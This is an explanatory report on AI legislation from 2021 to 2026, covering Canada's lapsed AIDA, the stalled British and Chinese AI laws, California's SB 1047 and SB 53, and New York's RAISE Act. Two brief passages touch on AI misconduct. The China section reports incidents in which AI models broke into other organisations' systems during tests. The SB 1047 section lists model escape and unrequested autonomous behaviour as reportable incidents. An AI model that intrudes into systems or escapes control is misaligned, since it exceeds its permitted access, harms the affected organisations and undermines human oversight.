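When the Commission confirmed the withdrawal, it promised to learn from the negotiations but announced no successor. Parliament's advisers continued to recommend one. In a July 2025 study for the Legal Affairs Committee, the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini called for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. His proposal was close to what Parliament had requested in 2020 and went much further than the text the governments had just rejected.

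Parliament has since turned to narrower subjects. The Legal Affairs Committee unanimously approved the legal basis for a request for a law on AI and algorithmic management at work at the same meeting where it declined to sue. Frattone had suggested that liability rules for particular uses of AI might be more feasible than general ones.

Lawyers disagree about how much the lack of common rules matters. Peter Craddock, a partner at Keller and Heckman, told IAPP that differences between national laws do not usually lead to massively different outcomes. Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, expected countries to legislate separately, which would be especially expensive for small companies. Italy has started to do so, although it was one of the directive's most vocal opponents in the Council. Its AI law of September 2025 gave the government twelve months to write further rules, including on the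 burden of proof in civil claims over AI. The Commission had predicted this kind of divergence in 2022.

Courts have also given victims some access to information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles people in that position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

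The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. According to the Commission staff's 2024 note, this covers the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not how the system produced its output. A job applicant rejected by software could therefore learn from the employer that her score decided the outcome, and perhaps that a career break had lowered it. Neither right would give her the vendor's records on its training data, which the directive would have let her ask a court to disclose.

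## AI bills in Canada, the United Kingdom and China, 2021–2026

Three governments outside the European Union, those of Canada, Britain and China, had planned national AI laws but still had none in December 2026. Canada's government introduced a bill in 2022, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended early. The British government promised a bill in 2024 but never published one. China's cabinet included a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, stopped naming it in 2025, and returned to the idea in 2026. Explanations of what happened in Britain and China rely more on guesswork because neither government released an official text, whereas Canada's bill left a long public record of speeches, letters and amendments.

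### What Canada's bill required

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill contained three acts. The first would have replaced the privacy law for private companies, and the second would have set up a tribunal for privacy cases. The government had already tried to pass these two as Bill C-11, which lapsed at the 2021 election. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was new.

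According to a guide by the Canadian law firm Gowling WLG, AIDA would have covered businesses that designed, developed, offered or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. Federal government bodies would have been exempt.

Most of the duties applied only to "high-impact" systems. A company had to assess whether its system was one. If so, it had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, keep records, and publish a plain-language description of the system. According to the law firm BLG (2022), it also had to notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. The minister could demand records, order an audit, and stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

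A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The act would also have created an offence for systems likely to cause serious harm, with higher fines and possible prison terms.

Unlike the AI Liability Directive, AIDA was meant to prevent harm, and it gave victims no new right to compensation. A vendor of high-impact hiring software that marked women down for career breaks would have had to look for the bias itself. An applicant the software rejected would still have had to sue under existing law.

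### The missing definition

It was unclear from the bill whether hiring software was high-impact, because the bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations", which the government would write after Parliament passed the act. Elizabeth May, a Green Party MP, called this definition a tautology and asked the House, "When will we know what the bill means?", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

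Canadian laws often leave technical detail to regulations, which ministers can update faster than Parliament can amend a statute. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin called AIDA an "authorising framework" for this reason. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published in 2023, presented the act as the first step towards a new regulatory system. The government expected consultation and drafting to take about two more years after the bill passed.

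The objection was that this detail decided whom the law covered. MPs could not judge the cost to companies or the benefit to the public without knowing how many kinds of system the duties would cover. The European Parliament's 2020 draft on AI liability had left a similar detail undefined, but it was only a request to the Commission.

Critics also objected that the AI and Data Commissioner, who would enforce the act, would be a senior official in the department of the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The act's definition of harm covered only individuals, so it left out damage to a community or to an election.

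May and the member for Windsor West also complained that Bill C-27 was "three bills in one". MPs who wanted stronger privacy law had to deal with an untested AI law too. The Speaker allowed a separate vote on AIDA at second reading, the first vote on a bill's principle, but the acts then went to the same committee. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' articles, AIDA's inclusion was a big surprise to many people, and the government had held no significant consultation with industry or civil society beforehand.

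### Late amendments

The government accepted much of the first criticism only after the committee had begun its hearings. In autumn 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the committee that he would propose amendments. He sent the full text on 28 November, more than 17 months after introducing the bill. The letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) grouped the changes into five areas: high-impact systems, alignment with other countries' rules, duties along the AI supply chain, general-purpose systems, and the commissioner's role.

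Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the main change. A system would now be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class listed in a schedule to the act. There were seven classes:

- employment decisions
- decisions on providing services to individuals
- the processing of biometric data
- the moderation and ranking of online content
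- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

Hiring software was therefore covered. The government could still change the list by regulation, but Parliament would have voted on a first version.

The new text in effect gave the committee a second bill to examine. It extended duties to machine learning models as well as complete systems, though Fasken (2023), another law firm, found it unclear whether some models used in AI systems might escape regulation altogether. It also included duties for general-purpose systems, which the original bill lacked because the government had introduced it five months before ChatGPT's release.

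### Why AIDA lapsed

The committee began going through Bill C-27 clause by clause in spring 2024 and had not finished by 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would not sit until 24 March. Fasken (2025) described the pending bills as "entirely terminated".

Prorogation is the documented cause of the bill's failure, but it does not explain why the bill was still in committee after two and a half years. The late definition was probably part of the reason, since the government spent the first half of that time defending a text it later rewrote. Bundling probably contributed too, because disputes over the privacy tribunal took up time the AI act also needed. Even a finished bill might have failed, because the Liberals had no majority and a dispute over unrelated government documents had blocked most business in the House of Commons since September 2024.

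Prorogation also does not explain why the government did not reintroduce AIDA. It ended Bill C-26, on cybersecurity, too, but Mark Carney's new government reintroduced that bill within months of winning the 2025 election. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation and should concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. Blair Attard-Frost's *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025) places the act's death in "a historic bout of political turbulence". That turbulence ended in spring 2025, but the act did not return, so a change in policy is the better explanation.

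### What Canada has done since

In June 2026 the Canadian government acted on AI and privacy separately. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, reported that a new AI strategy, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and a long-awaited privacy bill all came within two weeks.

Bill C-34, an online safety bill introduced on 10 June, would also regulate the companies behind AI chatbots. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported that the companies would have to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content, and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. These rules are much narrower than AIDA, which would have covered hiring, policing and health care.

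The bill has drawn a milder version of the old complaint. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, welcomed it but said its effect would depend on how the details were worked out. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Ridder (2026) reports that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown thought the government would need to go further and address chatbots' tendency to flatter their users.

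Canada is working with other countries on the most advanced models. Solomon said in September 2026 that it was "advocating alongside our partners" on safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

### Britain's promise of binding rules

Britain's Conservative government decided in 2023 not to pass an AI law. Existing regulators would apply common principles within their own fields, and leading developers voluntarily agreed to let a new AI Safety Institute test their models. The only AI bill to make progress came from Lord Holmes, a Conservative backbench peer, and proposed a central AI authority. It passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but lapsed because of the general election. He introduced it again in 2025, but backbench bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time in the Commons.

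Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the government's list of bills did not include one on AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in autumn 2024 that he would legislate the following year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute independent of government.

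The British government did not publish a bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had intended to publish one before Christmas but had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration. That month Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. By June Kyle was planning a larger bill for the next parliamentary session, covering both AI safety and copyright. This would have combined the frontier rules with the subject of Britain's most bitter dispute over AI, much as Canada had combined AIDA with privacy legislation. Kyle left the post in September 2025.

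A year later UK ministers still would not commit themselves. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported a government spokesperson's warning that current rules, which are general laws on subjects such as data protection, competition, product safety and employment, might eventually prove inadequate as AI advanced. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

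### Why ministers now reject a British law

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass", and that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His other reason was that companies in the United States and China do most of the frontier development (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

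This is the clearest public explanation a minister has given, and companies do sometimes hold products back. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But the same developers still sell in the EU under the AI Act, which already binds the makers of the most powerful models. Britain is a smaller market and might have less leverage. Reynolds's argument also applied in 2024, when the frontier companies were just as foreign and Labour promised to regulate them anyway, so it cannot by itself explain why Labour changed its mind. The reported wish to stay close to Washington can explain it, but those reports rely on anonymous sources.

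Ministers may be seeking some of the same powers through another bill. In October 2026 the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their products. The clause does not strictly contradict Reynolds, because a power to test products is different from a duty on every developer to undergo testing before release. If Parliament passes it, though, Britain will gain authority over frontier developers through a cybersecurity law, without the AI bill that Labour promised.

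### The copyright exception

Britain had more definite plans for the data used to train AI, but dropped them twice. Text and data mining means copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them, including to train AI models. Since 2014, British law has allowed it without the copyright owner's permission, but only for non-commercial research.

After a consultation that opened in 2021, the UK government announced in June 2022 that it would extend its copyright exception for text and data mining to cover any purpose. Copyright owners could still have charged for access to their works, but they could not have opted out of mining by anyone with lawful access. A novelist whose publisher sold her books online, for example, could not have stopped an AI company from buying one copy of each and training on them.

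Musicians, publishers, authors and photographers objected that they would lose licensing income to companies whose products might compete with them. A House of Lords committee urged ministers to pause. On 1 February 2023, George Freeman, the science minister, told MPs that the government would not proceed with the proposal. The cause is well documented because the objections were public and the minister acknowledged them. The government then asked the creative and AI industries to agree on a voluntary code. A year later, it conceded that they could not agree on one.

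In December 2024 the Labour government proposed a compromise in its consultation on copyright and AI. Its preferred option would have allowed commercial data mining of copyrighted works unless their owners opted out, and required developers to disclose more about their training data. The EU had adopted a similar exception in 2019. Under this option, the novelist could have refused, but only if her refusal reached the developer. A notice on her own website would not have covered extracts on a bookseller's page or a pirated copy elsewhere, and she would have had to learn about the opt-out system before a company trained on her work.

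More than 1,000 musicians released an almost silent album in protest. In the House of Lords, Beeban Kidron, a film director, led repeated attempts to add transparency rules for AI developers to a data bill already before Parliament. The Commons rejected them each time, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 with only a duty to report on the subject. Of the more than 11,000 responses to the government's consultation, only about 3% supported the government's preferred option, while 88% wanted developers to obtain licences in all cases. Copyright owners had organised their members to reply, so the figures reflect the strength of their campaign more than public opinion.

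Kyle said he regretted stating a preference, and by the time the report appeared in March 2026, the government no longer had one. AI companies had wanted the exception for years, and some warned that they would train their models in other countries without it. Those warnings may have kept the exception under consideration, but they did not outweigh a campaign by famous musicians and writers with allies in every party.

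### China's planned AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, drafts many laws and submits them to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most legislation. Both bodies publish annual plans that rank bills by how soon they expect to act on them. The Communist Party's leadership approves important bills.

The State Council's legislative plan for 2023 listed 17 bills to submit that year and put a draft AI law on a separate, long list of bills in preparation. The 2024 plan listed the draft again. In *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the American law firm Akin Gump expected the State Council to submit the draft that year and noted that it was not public.

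Scholars also published their own drafts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The second version, from April 2024, would require developers to get a licence only for activities on a restricted list and to register the rest. These texts had no official status, although foreign readers sometimes mistook them for the government's plan.

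The official plans then became vaguer:

| Plan | How it described AI legislation |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 and 2024 | A draft AI law, in preparation for submission |
| Standing Committee, 2024 | Research on projects for AI's "healthy development" |
| State Council, 2025 | Legislative work on AI's "healthy development" |
| Standing Committee, 2026 | Research and drafting on AI's "healthy development", with review if conditions allow |
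| State Council, 2026 | Faster work on comprehensive AI legislation |

The 2024 wording comes from a summary by NPC Observer (2024), which tracks the legislature, and the 2025 wording from a translation in National Law Review. "Healthy development" could mean a comprehensive law, several smaller ones or no law soon. Trivium China, a consultancy, concluded in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law had not moved up the legislative agenda.

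### China's reasons for waiting

In spring 2025 Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the National People's Congress's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in Beijing that there was no urgent need for a comprehensive AI law. He was also reluctant to copy the EU AI Act's risk-based classification of systems, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). A year later, another legislative official still favoured a tailored approach, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

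Some outside observers think that China has put growth first. Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, argued that China's AI rules offered the public little protection and mainly signalled to industry that the state supported it. She wrote this before the cabinet stopped naming the law, so her argument is not direct evidence of why it did so. Her argument is consistent with Zhou's caution about the European model, but Zhou did not say that the aim was to spare companies.

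The government could also wait because its ministries had already issued narrower rules. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, surveyed these rules in *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*.

- **Recommendation algorithms (March 2022).** Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Services that could sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the authorities and undergo a security assessment.
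- **Synthetic media (January 2023).** Similar filing duties apply to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and to the firms that supply the technology.
- **Generative AI (August 2023).** Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must use lawful training data and take steps to make the output accurate. The first draft had required them to guarantee accuracy, and regulators relaxed it after consultation.
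- **Human-like companions (April 2026).** The University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation explains that these measures cover services that simulate a personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Customer service bots fall outside them.

These rules are binding, but ministries issued them without a vote in the legislature. According to a Huanqiu report on the justice ministry's plans, deputy minister Wu Zeng praised "small, fast and flexible" lawmaking in March 2026, and the examples were food safety and cruise ship supplies. The AI rules follow the same pattern, since each covers one kind of service soon after it becomes popular. But because they regulate services, they leave gaps between them, including powerful models that a company uses only internally.

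In October 2025 the legislature also amended a general law, the Cybersecurity Law, to add provisions on AI, including stronger monitoring of security risks, China Services Info reported.

### The November 2026 announcement

The cabinet's language grew firmer during 2026. Its annual plan in May called for faster work on comprehensive legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the "AI Law" by name, ITHome reported.

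On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation and on separate laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national AI law. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test products under supervision and lighter rules, according to iFeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

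iFeng, a Chinese news site, linked the timing to incidents earlier in the year in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. That is the outlet's interpretation, and the cabinet had called for faster legislation in May, before it could have responded to anything that happened over the summer. Wang's own remarks on safety began from almost the same premise as Reynolds's a month later, that no country can deal with AI alone. Reynolds used it to argue against a national law, whereas Wang combined it with a promise of one.

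The planning agency does not control the legislature's timetable. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, last revised in April, lists 34 bills for review. AI legislation is not among them but in a later group, for which agencies still have to do the research and drafting.

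## California's SB 1047 and the narrower state laws that followed, 2023–2026

California's legislature passed an AI bill, SB 1047, whereas Britain and China never published one and Canada's never left committee. SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed laws based on SB 53.

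Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the full text in February 2024. He called it a "commonsense measure" to write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The leading developers had promised the White House in 2023 that outsiders would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

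### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Few if any models had passed both thresholds by then. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. A start-up that adapted one of Meta's models for $1 million would have had none of a developer's duties.

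The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

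SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for harm caused by its model repeating a chemistry textbook.

### What developers had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown had to stop the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including whether someone could modify the model to cause it. The developer had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

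Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was a form of fault liability, since reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not have known in advance how much care a court would expect.

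From 2026, the bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output). They also included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

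Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and their employer could not punish them for it. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and it covered warnings about any dangerous AI model, even one too small for the bill's other rules to apply. Companies also had to offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

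The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud companies, to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut those customers off.

### Enforcement

The bill let the attorney general, but not victims, sue a developer for breaking these rules. Victims would still have had to rely on existing law, which the bill left in place. The penalty for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and a court order to stop the violation.

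Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing power to train a model and publishes its weights. A criminal group removes the safeguards and uses the model to shut down a regional power grid, causing $600 million of damage. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show that the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it, and that the attackers could not easily have found the same information elsewhere. The court would then have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care, for example by testing what the model could do without its safeguards. If not, the company would have faced a penalty of up to $30 million, plus damages that could have been far larger. If it had tested thoroughly, it might have owed nothing under the bill.

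The bill would also have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability.

### The amendments of August 2024

The bill was stricter when Wiener introduced it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state entity to oversee the development of covered models. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed that entity and made several other changes, many of which Anthropic had requested in a July letter.

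| | Before 15 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| False statement of compliance | Perjury, which is a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Penalties on developers before any harm | For any violation | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
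| Fine-tuned models | Covered if they passed a computing threshold | Covered only if fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |

The governor and the legislature would have appointed the board's members, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The board would have had to approve the agency's regulations, including annual updates to the computing thresholds starting in 2027.

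The Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Who wanted it and who did not

AI companies disagreed about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models, because the models affect national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Two former OpenAI employees replied that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill had been proposed. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it, though he called the decision tough.

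In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and asked them to punish developers for bad outcomes instead of prescribing safety practices before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers amended it in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain.

Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and other people can remove the safeguards. If tests showed that a model could help someone build a weapon, the bill's requirement of reasonable care would probably have meant keeping the weights private. Supporters considered this the purpose of the rule, while opponents considered it a threat to open research and to start-ups that build on free models. The rule would probably have stopped very few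 releases at first, because developers' published tests in 2024 had not found such abilities. Its later effect depended on how soon models became that dangerous.

Investors campaigned hardest against the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter warning that software developers could go to prison for failing to predict how others would misuse their models. Wiener answered that the perjury provision applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state. The August amendments removed the provision anyway, but the claim about prison had already spread widely.

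Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". They thought frontier safety was a matter for Congress and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes rather than the harm AI was already causing through disinformation and discrimination. But Congress had not passed a frontier safety law, and SB 1047 included a clause that it would not apply where federal law preempted it.

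The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared a Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Each side accused the other of having a financial interest. Li had co-founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz funded. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, a group linked to one of the bill's sponsors, had co-founded a company that tested AI models and might have gained from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake during the campaign.

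Both sides cited opinion polls. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times and found support rising from 59% in July to 70% in September. It described the bill mainly as a requirement for safety tests, with liability for developers who failed to take precautions. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against, after respondents were told that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. The warning about start-ups was misleading, because few small companies could spend $100 million on training a model, or even $10 million on fine-tuning one. But the institute's wording also favoured the bill, and most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the interviewer described it.

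### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for returning the bill:

1. **It covered only the largest models.** Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".
2. **It ignored how people used a model.** It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
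3. **It lacked an empirical basis.** Rules should follow from an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be warranted while Congress did nothing.

Newsom was partly right on the first point. The state could have lowered the computing threshold each year, but the bill fixed the $100 million cost minimum apart from inflation, so it would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million. Covering such models, though, would have brought in the smaller companies that the bill's opponents wanted to protect. His second objection suits a law on hiring or lending better than one on weapons and cyberattacks, where the risk comes from what a model can do. A model that summarises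 emails all day can still explain how to make a nerve agent if someone asks.

Newsom's veto message mentioned innovation only briefly and open-source developers not at all. Twelve days earlier, at a conference in San Francisco, he had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. His written reasons may therefore have left out an argument that mattered to him.

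Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations" and complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and argued that the bill would have put California's place as a global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk".

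Lawmakers did not try to override the governor's veto. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the bill's last action as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate, more than the two-thirds needed for an override, but its Assembly vote was six short of the 54 required.

### The expert report and SB 53

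Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had recruited leading researchers to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

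The experts published their final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes it at length. They wanted more transparency from developers, noting that tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. They also recommended that companies report incidents, that outsiders evaluate safety practices, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns about risks, even when no one has broken a law.

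Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. A developer whose models pass the 10²⁶ threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. It must also send the state a confidential summary about every three months of the risks from models it uses internally.

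SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no requirement to be able to shut one down. A company decides for itself what its framework promises, and breaks the law if it does not keep those promises. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that without such a law competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Under the law, a company can still weaken its promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

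If the developer in the power grid example had written a framework, followed it and reported the attack on time, it would owe the state nothing under SB 53. If it had ignored its framework, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, compared with up to $30 million plus damages under SB 1047. SB 53 penalizes only developers above the revenue threshold, so a smaller company would not face this fine for failing to report an incident.

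Even this text was the result of late cuts. According to the Assembly committee, lawmakers had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents in early September, among other things by:

- removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
- lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections
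- limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm

Dropping the audits went against the expert report, which had emphasised independent evaluation. The revenue threshold did too, since the experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size and pointed out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built an influential model. CalChamber and two technology trade groups quoted that warning in arguing against the bill and asked for amendments. They also called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive.

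LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025. The vote on SB 1047 had been 30 to 9, so legislators' support had hardly changed. The governor's view had changed, but his first objection to SB 1047 does not explain why. He had faulted that bill for covering only the largest models, and SB 53 also covers only large models and reserves its strictest duties for rich companies. His demand for evidence explains more. SB 53 followed a report he had commissioned, and the incident reports and risk summaries the law requires could supply the evidence he said was missing. SB 53 also removed the liability that the industry had fought, though he had not given liability as a reason for the veto.

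### How New York cut down the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The New York bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* put the penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

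Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act instead of vetoing it. A New York governor can sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass an agreed amendment, and she did so here. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the act in December 2025, shortly after the White House issued an order aimed at limiting state AI laws. The state Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and she signed it on 27 March 2026.

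The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the article that lawmakers had passed in June and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the other main reductions were a $500 million revenue threshold in place of the one based on computing power, and lower maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million.

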